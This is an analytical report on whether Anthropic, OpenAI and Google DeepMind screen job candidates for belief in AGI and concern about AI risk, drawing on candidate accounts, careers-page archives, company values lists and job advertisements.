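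Another candidate thought they were rejected for supporting open-source software. Republic World's *‘Support Open Source, Get Rejected?’ Anthropic Hiring Sparks ‘Culture Bias’ Row Online* summarises the candidate's post on a developer forum. The conversation with a recruiter began with past projects, then moved to open source and the philosophy of AI. The candidate said that improvements to infrastructure and tools should ideally benefit developers everywhere, not just one company. The recruiter reacted more strongly than the candidate expected, and seemed to see Anthropic as one of the few organisations that took long-term risks seriously. Anthropic turned the candidate down and advised them to "reflect" and perhaps get in touch again later.

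This comes closer to a stated reason than anything in the other accounts. An engineer who had failed on code would expect advice to practise, whereas "reflect" sounds like a comment on attitude. But nobody has verified the post, and it is odd that Anthropic would say even this much when its policy is to give no feedback on interviews. Anthropic doesn't seem to hold open source against applicants as such, since it tells them to put any open-source contributions at the top of their résumé. If the story is true, the problem was more likely the candidate's doubt that Anthropic deserves special trust, which would be a disagreement about strategy, not about whether AI is dangerous.

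Other rejected candidates don't blame their views. In Exponent's *Data Scientist Interview Experience*, one recalls "very personal questions" and a conversation about philosophy, but thinks a later technical round led to the rejection. In Glassdoor's *Software Engineer Interview* (2026), a candidate for a senior engineering job in New York called the process demanding but respectful, and thought the interviewers cared deeply about whether candidates understood the mission and could "reason seriously about the risks and benefits of advanced AI". Since neither had an obvious grievance about the culture interview, their descriptions of it are probably more reliable than those of people who blamed it for their rejection.

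### Candidates who did

People who pass the interview have less reason to write about it and more reason to be discreet. Ivan Vendrov is unusual in having written about it under his own name. *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026) describes how he joined in late 2022, when the office held about forty people. He wrote from memory, gives the gist of conversations rather than exact words, and changed some identifying details. He also warns that he was a junior employee for a short time.

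Vendrov was wavering between Anthropic and a two-month contract at OpenAI when one of Anthropic's co-founders took him aside after lunch. They talked about how to make AI go well. Vendrov said that "the government won't do anything about AI until it's far too late" and that any strategy would therefore have to rely on the market and civil society. The co-founder told him he was wrong, because serious people in Washington were watching closely. Vendrov now thinks this was the moment he decided to join.

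The conversation is weak evidence that Anthropic tolerates dissent, because Vendrov had already finished his interviews and the company had told him it wanted him. His disagreement was also about politics. He expected the government to act too late, which implies that he already believed in the danger.

The recruiter then asked Vendrov, "Would you like to pledge to donate two-thirds of your equity?" and added that all the co-founders had done so. Vendrov said yes. He remembers that it felt "a bit ambiguous" whether the offer depended on his answer.

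A pledge like this could be a costly signal, an act that shows commitment because someone without that commitment would find it too expensive. Two-thirds of an early employee's equity could be a fortune after the 2026 listing, but in 2022 nobody knew the shares would be worth so much. A candidate who suspects that the job depends on saying yes also has a selfish reason to say it. The evidence is one person's memory of one recruiter, so it can't establish that Anthropic routinely asked for such pledges, and the company's current offer to match donations is explicitly optional. The recruiter asked Vendrov to promise to give money away, whereas candidates who got the stock question in 2025 and 2026 only had to imagine losing it.

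Vendrov also gives the best hint that Anthropic hired people who weren't frightened of AI. He recalls a teammate saying that some of the staff were there to build cool things. Anthropic was already holding culture interviews by then, and The Washington Post found them mentioned, even for back-office and policy jobs, on an archived copy of the careers page from May 2022. So the teammate presumably had one. Perhaps the interviewer didn't mind, or the subject never came up. This isn't quite a case of a sceptic being hired, though, because a person can enjoy the technology without thinking the risks are imaginary.

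The anonymous candidates who succeeded reveal little about belief. The sales and marketing manager found the culture interview "tough", with many questions about values, philosophy and motivations. The questions were "quite cerebral", but the interviewers then expected specific examples. A software engineer who accepted an offer in spring 2026 wrote on Glassdoor about pair programming and unpredictable delays in streaming data, but didn't mention values. Some people who pass may not find the culture interview very memorable.

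### Independent thinking or the right worry?

If interviewers reward independent thinking whatever its conclusions, then some people who argue well that catastrophic risk is small should get offers. If they reward concern about large-scale risk, people who worry about other things should fail even when they argue well.

The rejections are weaker evidence that beliefs matter than they appear to be. A recruiter told an engineer who spoke to The Information that only a small percentage of applicants get through this interview unscathed. If, for illustration, four in five fail whatever they believe, then the researcher who worried about chatbots had an 80% chance of failing even if the interviewer had no objection to the topic. One offer to an outspoken sceptic would be more informative than a dozen such rejections. None of the candidates above fits that description, perhaps partly because people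 who think the danger is nonsense seldom apply to a company that talks about it so much.

There is decent evidence, up to a point, that Anthropic wants independent thinking. Candidates choose the subject when asked about an unusual belief, and it would be strange for a company that wanted only agreement to invite criticism of itself. The reference checks, which The Information reports can extend to friends, also fit, because a former manager can say whether someone is honest but is unlikely to know how worried they are about extinction.

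But several sources with no obvious connection to each other say that candidates have to engage with the risks. The unsuccessful engineer in New York thought so, and the data scientist advised others to study Anthropic's safety material and have examples ready. Exponent lists "pure enthusiasm without acknowledging risks" as a red flag. A Bloomberg reporter who interviewed candidates and recruiters said on air that Anthropic wants people "to be odd in many ways" and to push back. The reporter added that the company has "a very defined sense" of its culture and looks for people who fit it.

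These observations are compatible if Anthropic lets candidates reach their own conclusions about catastrophic risk but expects them to have thought seriously about it. The researcher may then have failed for leaving catastrophe out, not for disagreeing about it. A candidate who gave careful reasons for thinking extinction very unlikely might have done better than one who never brought it up. This is a guess, but it fits more of the accounts than either simpler explanation does.

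The standard probably also varies with the job. Pelaez reports that interviewers adapt their questions to the role. Research engineers may have to name the most pressing unsolved problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Product managers may have to describe a difficult decision. Only someone who has thought about how AI might go wrong can say much in answer to the first question, while anyone who has held a responsible job can answer the second.

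## How did OpenAI move from its charter to "AGI focus"?

OpenAI put AGI at the centre of its mission in the 2018 Charter, but did not make it one of the core values on its careers page until autumn 2023, when it replaced all six values with five new ones, headed by "AGI focus". Core values are the qualities a company says it expects of its staff, so applicants could reasonably read the new list as a guide to what interviewers wanted. It is much harder to establish whether interviewers changed anything, because OpenAI did not explain the new list and little is on record about its interviews in those years.

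### The promises in the Charter

OpenAI published the Charter in April 2018, after refining its strategy for about two years with advice from people inside and outside the company. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) simplified it to a plan to make machines smarter than people. OpenAI wrote that it would try to build safe AGI itself but would "also consider our mission fulfilled" if its work helped others to do so. Going by that sentence, a candidate who didn't mind which laboratory built AGI, as long as it went well, suited the mission better than one who badly wanted OpenAI to win.

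The rest of the Charter consists of commitments under four headings:

- Broadly distributed benefits. OpenAI will use any influence it gains over AGI for the benefit of all, and avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It expects to need a lot of money, but promises to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and backers, because its main duty is to humanity.
- Long-term safety. OpenAI will do the research needed to make AGI safe and encourage the rest of the field to adopt it. It worries that the last stages of development could become a race with no time for precautions.
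- Technical leadership. OpenAI must stay at the cutting edge. It expects AI to change society well before AGI arrives, and will try to lead in the areas that match its mission and expertise.
- Cooperative orientation. OpenAI will work with other research and policy institutions. In 2018 it published most of its research, but it already expected safety and security concerns to reduce this.

The charter's most unusual promise, in its section on long-term safety, is that OpenAI will stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The details would vary by case, but OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Employees who accepted this clause had to be willing to see years of their own work end in somebody else's success. Anthropic's question about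 the stock falling to zero tests much the same willingness. An OpenAI interviewer could easily have based a question on the clause, but there is no known account of anyone doing so.

A candidate could accept the Charter without believing that AGI was near. OpenAI wrote that the timeline "remains uncertain", so someone who expected AGI in 2090 could agree with every commitment. Someone who thought AGI was impossible could hardly do so, because most of the commitments assumed it could be built. For everyone else, agreeing with the Charter mainly meant agreeing with OpenAI's strategy, which was to stay among the leaders but stop competing if a careful rival was about to build AGI first.

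### How OpenAI applied it to staff

After spending three days at OpenAI's office, Karen Hao described a pay ladder with expectations about the Charter at each level in *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI’s Bid to Save the World* (MIT Technology Review, February 2020). The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) quotes her description of the Charter as "so sacred" that OpenAI tied employees' pay to how well they adhered to it. Hao wrote that Greg Brockman, then the chief technology officer, recited the text "like scripture".

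This evidence is about pay and promotion rather than interviews, so it suggests what OpenAI rewarded people for after they joined. It also concerns adherence rather than belief. A manager can judge whether an employee's projects are consistent with the Charter, but an engineer who privately thinks AGI is a fantasy can still meet that standard. A company that rewards employees for following its principles may have less need to test for them in interviews, because new employees have a reason to learn them.

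Hao drew on nearly three dozen interviews, but many of the sources insisted on anonymity, and the article divided its readers. In *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general)*, a discussion on a forum for effective altruists, one participant cited the computer scientist Rao Kambhampati, who thought the article had the tone of a hit piece without any revelation to justify it. Another agreed that the tone was more accusing than the content, but considered the main criticisms fairly reasonable. A third found some of the details about OpenAI's culture "deeply worrying", but allowed that Hao might have exaggerated. None of them disputed the claim about pay, but that is only mild support for it, since most of the participants seem to have been outsiders who couldn't have checked.

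Hao also found that staff voted every year on when AGI would arrive. The vote was mostly a fun way to bond, and estimates differed widely, but half the lab bet that AGI was likely within 15 years. This was a bold forecast for 2020, when the field still debated whether such systems were possible. If OpenAI was screening for the belief that AGI was near, though, it let through many people who doubted it, since about half the staff did not make that bet. Because the vote was about when AGI would come, most employees probably accepted that it would come eventually.

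### What interviewers may have asked

OpenAI's early candidates have shared far fewer recollections of their interview questions than Anthropic's candidates have. The available evidence is about what OpenAI wanted in a candidate rather than what its interviewers asked.

In an undated advertisement for a job researching how AI models work internally, OpenAI asked for applicants who were excited about its mission and "aligned with OpenAI's charter", and who had "thought deeply about technical paths to safe AGI". An interviewer for this job would have had good reason to bring up the Charter. But having thought about AGI is part of being competent at safety research, so the advertisement is poor evidence of what OpenAI expected from applicants for unrelated jobs, such as accounting.

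The most direct evidence about belief in AGI comes from OpenAI's leaders. *What OpenAI Really Wants*, a Wired profile (Levy, 2023), described the people at OpenAI as "fanatical" in their pursuit of safe AGI. Levy asked several executives whether someone could work there comfortably without believing that AGI was coming and that its arrival would be one of the greatest moments in history. Most didn't think so, and wondered why a nonbeliever would want to work there.

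That answer implies that OpenAI was relying on self-selection. Levy described an assumption that the workforce, then about 500 people, had "self-selected to include only the faithful". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also suggested that anyone hired would inevitably be drawn in. If few sceptics apply, and those who join change their minds, there is little reason to use interview time to look for them. The executives were also talking about who would be comfortable at OpenAI, not who would be eligible to work there. Still, an interviewer who finds it hard to imagine a sceptical colleague may well mark down a sceptical candidate without being told to.

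### A year of changes to the careers page

The Internet Archive saved several versions of OpenAI's careers page, which show how the company presented itself to applicants. In the version from 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT launched, OpenAI described its mission as "to build safe artificial general intelligence (AGI) which benefits all of humanity" and listed its six core values underneath. The Charter's mission was to "ensure" that AGI benefits everyone, whoever builds it, so OpenAI was already giving applicants a narrower version a year before "AGI focus".

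By 14 January 2023, the introduction to OpenAI's *Join us in shaping the future of technology* no longer mentioned AGI. It said the company wanted curious people to help it create "safe and beneficial AI". The values were the same as in October. By 18 March, OpenAI had lightly edited the values on the page, changing "heterogeneity of thought" to "diversity of thought" and "Pragmatic & Impact-Driven" to "Impact-driven".

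A year before journalists reported OpenAI's new values in October 2023, the page already mentioned AGI, but in its introduction rather than its values. AGI looked new because the journalists compared the new values with September's list, which left it out. Its move into the values still matters, because a core value describes what the company expects of each employee rather than what the company is for.

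### Six values become five

The table pairs each old value with the new value closest in subject. The old list uses the March 2023 wording, and the new list comes from OpenAI's *Core values*.

| Old value | OpenAI's explanation | Closest new value | OpenAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | AGI focus | OpenAI is committed to building "safe, beneficial AGI" with a massive positive impact on humanity's future, and anything that doesn't help is "out of scope" |
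| Audacious | Make bold bets and don't fear going against established norms | Scale | Scale is "magic" in models, systems, people, processes and ambitions, so "when in doubt, scale it up" |
| Thoughtful | Consider the consequences of the work thoroughly and welcome diversity of thought | None | |
| Unpretentious | Don't be put off by boring work or try to prove that you have the best ideas | Intense and scrappy | Work hard and with urgency, often on unglamorous things; be unpretentious, do what works and take the best ideas from anywhere |
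| Impact-driven | Be builders who care deeply about real-world implications and applications | Make something people love | Technology and products should have a "transformatively positive effect" on people's lives |
| Collaborative | The biggest advances grow from work across several teams | Team spirit | The biggest advances come from collaboration within and between teams, whose overall goals must stay "perfectly aligned"; nothing is someone else's problem |
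| Growth-oriented | Believe in feedback, and keep learning and growing | None | |

Matching the values is a matter of judgment. Business2Community, a business news site, matched "Audacious" with "AGI focus" and "Growth-oriented" with "Scale". The second match seems mistaken despite the similar words, because OpenAI had used "growth" to mean that people should learn from feedback, whereas "scale" is mostly about making things bigger.

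OpenAI kept more of its old list of values than the headlines suggested. The Independent's *ChatGPT creator quietly changes core values from ‘thoughtful’ to ‘scrappy’* (2023) reported that "intense and scrappy" had replaced words like "thoughtful" and "collaborative". But the first sentence about "Team spirit" is nearly a paraphrase of the old text on collaboration, and OpenAI kept the word "unpretentious" in its explanation of "Intense and scrappy". Only "Thoughtful" and "Growth-oriented" really disappeared.

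The values OpenAI added are more distinctive than the old ones, which any ambitious start-up could have published. Few companies outside AI would have a use for "AGI focus". "Scale" could be a general business slogan, but in an AI laboratory it also means a belief that larger models and more computing power are the way to make progress. Plenty of researchers who expected AGI disagreed with that. Someone who thought AGI would need a quite different method could have been wholly committed to "AGI focus" but doubtful about "scale".

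### When it changed, and OpenAI's silence

The news site Semafor reported the new list on 12 October 2023 and noted that the Internet Archive had captured the old one on 25 September, so OpenAI made the change between those dates. Other dates in the press are compatible with this. Al-Sibai, in *The Ever-So-Ethical OpenAI Just Replaced Its “Core Values” With Completely Different Ones*, cites a capture of the old list from 21 September, four days earlier than the one Semafor noted. The Independent gives a range ending on 16 October, four days after Semafor's report.

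OpenAI changed the values without announcing it, and did not immediately reply to Semafor's request for comment. The Independent asked whether the change signalled a new direction. Al-Sibai, writing for the technology site Futurism, asked which definition of AGI OpenAI meant, since Altman had used two that year. Neither article includes an answer, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have published an explanation since.

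The change was probably deliberate, not a by-product of a redesign, because the description of staff benefits on the same page stayed the same, including the mention of freshly baked cookies. It is unknown whether the chief executive, a recruiter or someone else at OpenAI decided to replace the values.

### What happened to safety

Safety appears only once on the new list, as the word "safe" in the explanation of "AGI focus", and isn't a value of its own. In the Charter, safety was one of four groups of commitments, and it included a promise that could have required the company to give up its lead.

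The old list had no safety value either and didn't contain the word, but "Thoughtful" partly covered safety. Considering the consequences of what one builds is a large part of safety in practice, and it applies to any employee. An applicant could still argue that safety had become more prominent, since it was now part of the first value. But "safe" in the new text describes the product that OpenAI intends to build and isn't an instruction to anyone to slow down and check. Business2Community found traces of thoughtfulness in the new values but called "when in doubt, scale it up" risky advice for a field that requires precision.

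The shift in emphasis matched what Levy had observed a few weeks earlier. In conversations at the office café, OpenAI's researchers seemed more excited by "build AGI" than by "make it safe". This is one reporter's impression, and people can take a duty seriously even if it excites them less than an ambition. But a list headed by "AGI focus" and "Intense and scrappy" was unlikely to do much to offset the staff's existing leaning towards building.

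An Anthropic interviewer who works from the company's values can give credit for concern about safety under "Ignite a race to the top on safety" or "Hold light and shade". An OpenAI interviewer in late 2023 would have had to fit it under "AGI focus". A candidate who had once delayed a product because of a possible harm would have had a strong example for "Thoughtful", but the same story could have counted against them with an interviewer looking for urgency.

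### What the lists would lead an interviewer to ask

Nobody outside OpenAI has shown that its interviewers scored candidates against either list. If they did, the old list would have led mostly to competency questions. An interviewer could ask about a time when the candidate took criticism well ("Growth-oriented"), did dull work because it had to be done ("Unpretentious") or changed a plan after thinking about who might get hurt ("Thoughtful"). A good engineer from a bank or a games company could answer all of these without knowing anything about AGI.

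Three of the new values lead to the same kind of question. An interviewer can ask about a time the candidate did very hard work to a tight deadline, made a product that people loved, or fixed a problem that was another team's job. The tone is tougher, and someone with a family might wonder how much intensity the company expects, but candidates don't need an opinion about AI to answer.

"AGI focus" and "Scale" invite questions about opinions, such as whether the candidate thinks AGI is achievable, why they want to build it, and whether bigger models will be enough. An interviewer could instead ask about behaviour for the first value, for instance when the candidate last dropped a promising project because it didn't serve the main goal. That question would test focus rather than views on AGI. It would also select different people, because it could favour a disciplined sceptic over an enthusiast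 who had never finished anything.

The "out of scope" sentence may have had practical consequences too. Suppose a researcher applied to OpenAI to build a system for reading medical scans. That would be a good example of caring about real-world applications under the old list, but under the new one the researcher would first have to explain how the project helps with AGI. They might be convinced that AGI was coming and still want to work on something else.

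### Did the new values change who got in?

OpenAI was arguably narrowing its test of belief. It moved AGI to the top of its list of values and declared everything else out of scope. It also stopped saying that it welcomed "diversity of thought", and began saying that the goals of its teams "have to remain perfectly aligned". Candidates with unorthodox views might reasonably have felt less welcome. But OpenAI began the sentence about alignment by acknowledging that its teams had "increasingly different identities and priorities", so it may simply have worried that teams in a fast-growing company were working towards different goals. Employees could share the goal of building AGI without agreeing on how likely they were to reach it.

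The evidence better supports the view that OpenAI was stating openly what it already expected. Levy's profile was circulating by 18 September 2023, a week before the Internet Archive captured the old list. So most of the executives Levy asked already thought a nonbeliever would be out of place while "Thoughtful" and "Growth-oriented" were still official values. The old careers page also quoted Anna Makanju of the public policy team as saying that colleagues "recognize the importance of what they're building". Semafor noted in its report on the change that OpenAI had said for years that it wanted to develop AGI.

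Al-Sibai was more dismissive, calling the list "corporate blather" and asking whether values that a company can replace so easily were ever really core. The unannounced wording changes in early 2023 fit this view, since they look like edits to an advertisement. But Al-Sibai also thought the new list revealed a single-minded focus on AGI, which is hard to reconcile with calling it blather. A list can show what a company's leadership cares about even if it is a poor guide to how interviewers score candidates.

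There are also some signs that OpenAI uses its values in practice. At *Careers at the Frontier Part Two*, a recruiting event in August 2025, the company said it wanted candidates to walk into interviews "confident that you understand our values", but this was nearly two years after the change, so it's weak evidence about 2023. *Culture values*, an undated page of office-design guidelines, repeats the five values almost word for word and presents them as principles that shape OpenAI's offices. It is unclear who wrote the page. If it is genuine, the values had some use outside recruitment, but that doesn't show that OpenAI rejected applicants because of them. The pay ladder is a better precedent, because it suggests that OpenAI had been willing to judge individual employees against a published statement of principles.

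The new list probably made an existing expectation explicit, and there is no good evidence that it changed how interviewers scored anyone. It could still have made OpenAI's staff more uniform by changing who applied, even if the company rejected no additional candidates. The executives who spoke to Levy assumed that nonbelievers would stay away, and "AGI focus" at the top of the careers page gave nonbelievers a clearer reason to. Someone who cared mostly about careful work might also have looked for "Thoughtful", failed to find it and applied elsewhere.

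The Charter has outlasted OpenAI's list of five values. In the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG re Notice of Conditions of Non-Objection* (2025), an agreement about OpenAI's restructuring, the company committed its new for-profit arm to publishing the Charter. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast episode about the restructuring, treats the Charter as still binding, including the promise to stop competing and assist a rival. "AGI focus" headed OpenAI's values for less than two and a half years. By March 2026, the five values had gone from the careers page, and OpenAI's *Develop safe, beneficial AI systems* had "Humanity first" at the top. A month later, Altman (2026) began *Our principles* with the benefits of AI in general. The Charter, by contrast, had mentioned AGI 12 times, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes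 since the 2018 version*.

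## Does OpenAI screen candidates for belief in AGI today?

OpenAI expects candidates to care about its mission, but there is little evidence that it asks most of them whether they believe in AGI. AGI is still among its published values and appears in many of its job ads. But its recruiters describe ordinary questions about motivation, and there is no known account from 2024 to 2026 of a candidate failing because of an opinion about AGI. Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI or from companies that sell interview preparation, so it is much weaker than the evidence about Anthropic.

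### From "AGI focus" to "Feel the AGI"

Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Careers Page*, a copy made on 20 March 2026, shows four values:

- Humanity first. Staff should be passionate about benefiting people and society through their work.
- Act with humility. They should recognise the limits of their knowledge and stay open to "the possibility of being wrong".
- Feel the AGI. AGI will be "powerful in an unprecedented way", with an upside and a downside, so building it takes rigour, imagination and "a deep sense of responsibility".
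- Ship joy. OpenAI's research should lead to products that can transform how people live.

Below these, OpenAI lists four "operating principles" about how staff work together: "Find a way", "Creativity over control", "Update quickly" and "Intense focus". AGI comes up once more there, where OpenAI says flexibility is key to progress "on the path to AGI".

The list is older than that copy. By 18 July 2025, an unrelated company called Recommend had pasted most of it into a test version of its own careers page, *Shape how productivity and creativity merge with AI*. The 2023 list was new when Semafor's *OpenAI has quietly changed its 'core values'* came out that October, so "AGI focus" lasted less than two years. Recommend's version lacks "Intense focus", which OpenAI may have added later or Recommend may have left out.

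Only "Feel the AGI" requires anything like a belief about AI. Like the Charter, it assumes that AGI can be built but gives no date.

It is also less demanding than "AGI focus". OpenAI no longer calls everything else "out of scope", and it now acknowledges AGI's risks, which it didn't mention in the 2023 list. A candidate could more easily fit a story about caution to this list than to the old one.

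### What OpenAI tells candidates to expect

In its interview guide, OpenAI lists "alignment with our mission and values" among the things it cares about, along with collaboration, communication and openness to feedback. It doesn't set aside a stage for judging that alignment. The final interviews focus on the candidate's "area of expertise", and the guide gives detailed criteria only for engineers: well-designed solutions, good code, performance and test coverage. OpenAI advises candidates to read both its Charter and a textbook on deep learning.

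OpenAI's wording is too inconsistent to support fine distinctions. In one part of the guide it says it wants people passionate about "safe AGI", and in another it says all its employees are dedicated to "safe artificial intelligence". The standard company paragraph in its job advertisements uses a third term, "general-purpose artificial intelligence". If OpenAI were rejecting candidates specifically for not believing in AGI, it would probably be more careful about which of these it asked them to support.

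OpenAI (2025) is more direct about motivation in a tip sheet for candidates. It tells them to prepare a thoughtful answer to "Why OpenAI?", says it looks for people who are "inspired by this mission", and encourages them to ask interviewers about the mission. A candidate can be inspired by a goal without predicting that anyone will reach it, and OpenAI doesn't ask for that prediction.

### What its recruiters say they ask

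At OpenAI's *Careers at the Frontier* event in July 2025, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, then the company's head of recruiting, gave its fullest public account of what it looks for in candidates. He had been in the job for only five weeks, so he relied on notes from his team. He named seven qualities: ownership, a builder's mentality, curiosity, motivation, excellence, humility and teamwork. Motivation is the closest to the mission, and he explained it as "why do you want to come here". He also advised candidates to work out how their past work "intersects with our mission".

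His reason for caring about motives resembles Dario Amodei's. OpenAI gives its staff a lot of autonomy and has no blueprint for building AGI or releasing it responsibly, so it depends on how they act unsupervised. Candela recalled hearing the cellist Yo-Yo Ma say he would need to know who had built an AI, and what their intentions and values were, before he could trust it. This is a good reason to look for responsible people, but not to favour those who expect AGI soon.

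Two of his colleagues went into more detail that September, in OpenAI's *Careers at The Frontier* (2025). Sarah Warkov, who finds and first interviews candidates for the robotics team, listed her common questions:

- What interested you in OpenAI?
- How does AI affect your life today?
- When did you have to learn something completely new quickly?
- What is the biggest technical challenge you have faced, and how did you approach it?

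An engineer who thinks AGI is a muddled idea could answer all of these truthfully. Red Avila, a recruiter who usually meets candidates later in the process, asks them what success in the job would feel like. He also asks them to imagine that the job isn't working out after six months and to explain why. A sceptic might find the second question harder to answer truthfully, because one reason could be that they were tired of hearing about AGI.

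Avila did mention belief when explaining OpenAI's success, which he said came down to whether everyone was on board with the mission: "Do you have a connection to it? And do you believe in it?" He was describing what makes a workforce effective rather than listing interview questions. Believing in the mission could also mean thinking it worthwhile, which doesn't require a prediction about AGI.

Warkov made the strongest statement about safety, saying that OpenAI wants people to be concerned about the safety of what it is building and that this is "a huge thing that we look for when we're speaking with people". But none of her common questions is about safety. Perhaps she listens for it in answers to other questions, or colleagues ask about it later. A candidate with a real concern about safety would probably do well to raise it.

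### AGI in the job advertisements

OpenAI's advertisements show more clearly that it wants different things from different staff. In a sample of seven, three ask for excitement about AGI, and all three are for safety researchers:

- Safety research (three advertisements). In OpenAI's *Researcher, Safety Oversight*, the first quality sought is being "excited about OpenAI's mission of building safe, universally beneficial AGI" and "aligned with OpenAI's charter". The same line comes first in OpenAI's *Researcher, Robustness & Safety Training* and OpenAI's *Researcher, Trustworthy AI*.
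- Other research (one). OpenAI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, Personal AGI North Stars* has AGI in the job title, but the qualities sought are all technical or about working style.
- Sales (three). In OpenAI's *Account Director, Tech*, the last of 13 qualities is to "care deeply about responsible AI development". OpenAI's *Account Director, Insurance* and OpenAI's *Account Director, Commercial* ask for nothing about the mission, AGI or safety.

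The sample is not random, and it is tiny compared with the 724 openings on OpenAI's site in July 2026. The three safety jobs belong to one department, Safety Systems, so their identical line probably comes from a template rather than three managers' separate decisions. OpenAI introduces all these qualities with "You might thrive in this role if you", which is softer than a requirement.

OpenAI's team introductions follow a different pattern. Of five sales advertisements, four open with the mission and name AGI. They include *Account Director, Large Enterprise* and *Account Director, Startups*, as well as the technology and insurance jobs above. Engineering advertisements are more likely to open with the product, as in *Software Engineer, ChatGPT Infrastructure*, *Software Engineer, ChatGPT Shopping* and *Software Engineer, Enterprise Verticals*. *Full Stack Software Engineer, Growth* comes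 closer to the mission, with a promise to spread the benefits of AI and see that people use it safely, but it refers to AI rather than AGI.

The posting for a job selling ChatGPT to insurers mentions AGI in its first line, while the one for a job building its shopping features doesn't. This is probably because the sales department uses a standard opening paragraph that cites the mission to advertise the company, since it would be strange for OpenAI to care more about the salesperson's views. The lists of qualities sought are better evidence of what interviewers assess, and outside safety research they hardly mention AGI.

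In an advertisement for its recruiting team, reposted by the job board DrJobs, OpenAI says its mission requires people who are both brilliant and "deeply aligned with our values." Recruiters hired on those terms may well look for the same alignment in other candidates, even if the advertisement for a particular job doesn't mention it.

### What candidates report

The best account of an OpenAI interview since 2024 from a named person is Candela's. When he asked how his interviews had gone, his recruiter told him that people particularly appreciated his humility, because he was willing to take a job many levels below others he could have had. He concluded that OpenAI values people who come for the mission and don't care too much about titles.

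Accepting a lower rank is better evidence of commitment than praising the mission, because it means giving something up. But Candela may not have given up much, since OpenAI pays well (its safety oversight job starts at $380,000 before equity) and soon promoted him. His account also comes from someone who got the job and later ran recruiting, and he didn't say whether anyone had asked him about AGI.

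The other evidence is secondhand. Harvard career services' *How to get and ace interviews at OpenAI* (2025), with advice from the coaching firm Rora, recommends learning the company's mission and preparing for "big-picture" questions. Those questions might include AGI, but the firm gives no examples. It puts much more emphasis on programming, telling candidates they need to be "a coding machine".

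Interview-preparation companies describe a similar process. IGotAnOffer's *OpenAI software engineer interview* draws on hundreds of candidates' reports from Glassdoor and Blind, and tells engineers to expect coding, system design and close questioning about past projects. Design Gurus' *What Is the OpenAI Interview Process Like?* says the conversation about behaviour and team fit is "not a formality", but the topics it lists are ownership, speed and working with others. Exponent's *OpenAI Interview Process* lists no values round among the usual stages, but its description of the final interviews closely follows OpenAI's guide, so it may not be independent confirmation.

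Testlify, which sells hiring software, disagrees, calling mission alignment "a real gate" and saying that most hiring processes at OpenAI end with a "culture, or founder, loop". This is probably wrong for most jobs, since OpenAI would have had little reason to pilot a mission interview in October 2026 if most candidates already had one. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, has also said that the company should screen more, which suggests that it doesn't already have a strict filter.

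OpenAI may consider belief in AGI despite the lack of reports. Interview preparation companies write mostly for engineers, who want help with code, and candidates have little reason to post about a question as ordinary as "Why OpenAI?" Anthropic's question about worthless stock spread partly because it is so strange. An OpenAI interviewer could ask a bland question and mark a candidate down for dismissing AGI in the answer, and the candidate would have no reason to think AGI had affected the result.

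### Differences between jobs

Candidates for safety research jobs are the most likely to have to discuss AGI, because the work requires it. An interviewer could fairly ask someone who claims to be "aligned with OpenAI's charter" what they think of the Charter. By late 2026 that could be awkward. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026) found that the company's new principles don't mention stepping aside for a careful rival. Instead, OpenAI describes itself as "a much larger force in the world" and promises to be transparent about changes to its principles. A candidate who admires the Charter mainly for its promise to step aside would match the job advertisement, but might not match the company's current plans.

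Product engineers seem to face fewer questions of this kind, although OpenAI's leaders think about products in terms of AGI. In *Joining OpenAI at 10*, an account of the company's culture, the executive Fidji Simo describes products as steps towards AGI. She says staff often debate whether even a very successful product would be a distraction, which is close to the old "out of scope" rule. Simo calls this way of thinking one of the biggest surprises of working there. Companies hire executives differently from engineers, but her surprise suggests that people can join OpenAI without fully grasping how much AGI matters there.

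Sales interviewers have even less reason to ask about AGI, since the qualities in their advertisements are nearly all about revenue, customers and experience.

OpenAI first used its mission interview for candidates in marketing and human resources, roles far from AGI research. This may be because a safety researcher's opinions on AGI come out in technical discussions anyway, while a marketing candidate could go through a whole day of interviews without mentioning it.

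## What does Google DeepMind ask of candidates?

Google DeepMind mostly asks candidates for examples of their past work, and seems to raise its mission mainly by asking why they want to join. It appears to have dropped its culture interview, while OpenAI has begun to pilot a mission interview. Several candidates from 2018 to 2023 described a round on culture or behaviour, and interviewers asked at least two candidates about AGI. The accounts from 2025 and 2026 mention neither a culture round nor AGI. Nearly all of these accounts are short anonymous posts on Glassdoor, so they are weaker evidence than the press reports about Anthropic.

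### The official guide

In its interview guide, Google DeepMind lists four stages: initial interviews, skills interviews, final interviews, and a decision and offer. It takes a "competency-based approach" in many of the interviews and recommends the STAR method, in which candidates describe a situation, their task, their action and the result. It also wants candidates to give figures. A candidate asked about quality would do better to explain how they found a fault and halved the error rate than to say how much they care about quality.

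Interviewers assess candidates for technical and non-technical jobs on "clearly defined criteria". Google DeepMind doesn't publish these, so outsiders can't tell whether commitment to the mission is one of them. In the guide, the company advises candidates to prepare by thinking about how the mission "resonates with you personally", looking up the company's core values and considering what excites them about its future.

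Candidates could follow that advice without mentioning AGI or any danger from it. A biologist, for example, could say the mission resonates because AI helps find drugs, and a former teacher could talk about tutoring.

An employee who refers a candidate has to vouch for the candidate's alignment with the mission as well as their work, so referred candidates go through some mission screening before any interview. How much this filters out depends on how seriously employees take it, and people who apply through the website skip it.

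### Confidentiality, and the link with Google

Google DeepMind says that having candidates sign a non-disclosure agreement lets it share information with them more freely. The guide doesn't specify whether the agreement covers interview questions, but a cautious candidate might assume it does. This could be one reason there are so few detailed accounts. That caution doesn't explain why recent accounts leave out AGI, though, because candidates post the coding questions they were asked, which the company has more reason to protect than a question about their opinions.

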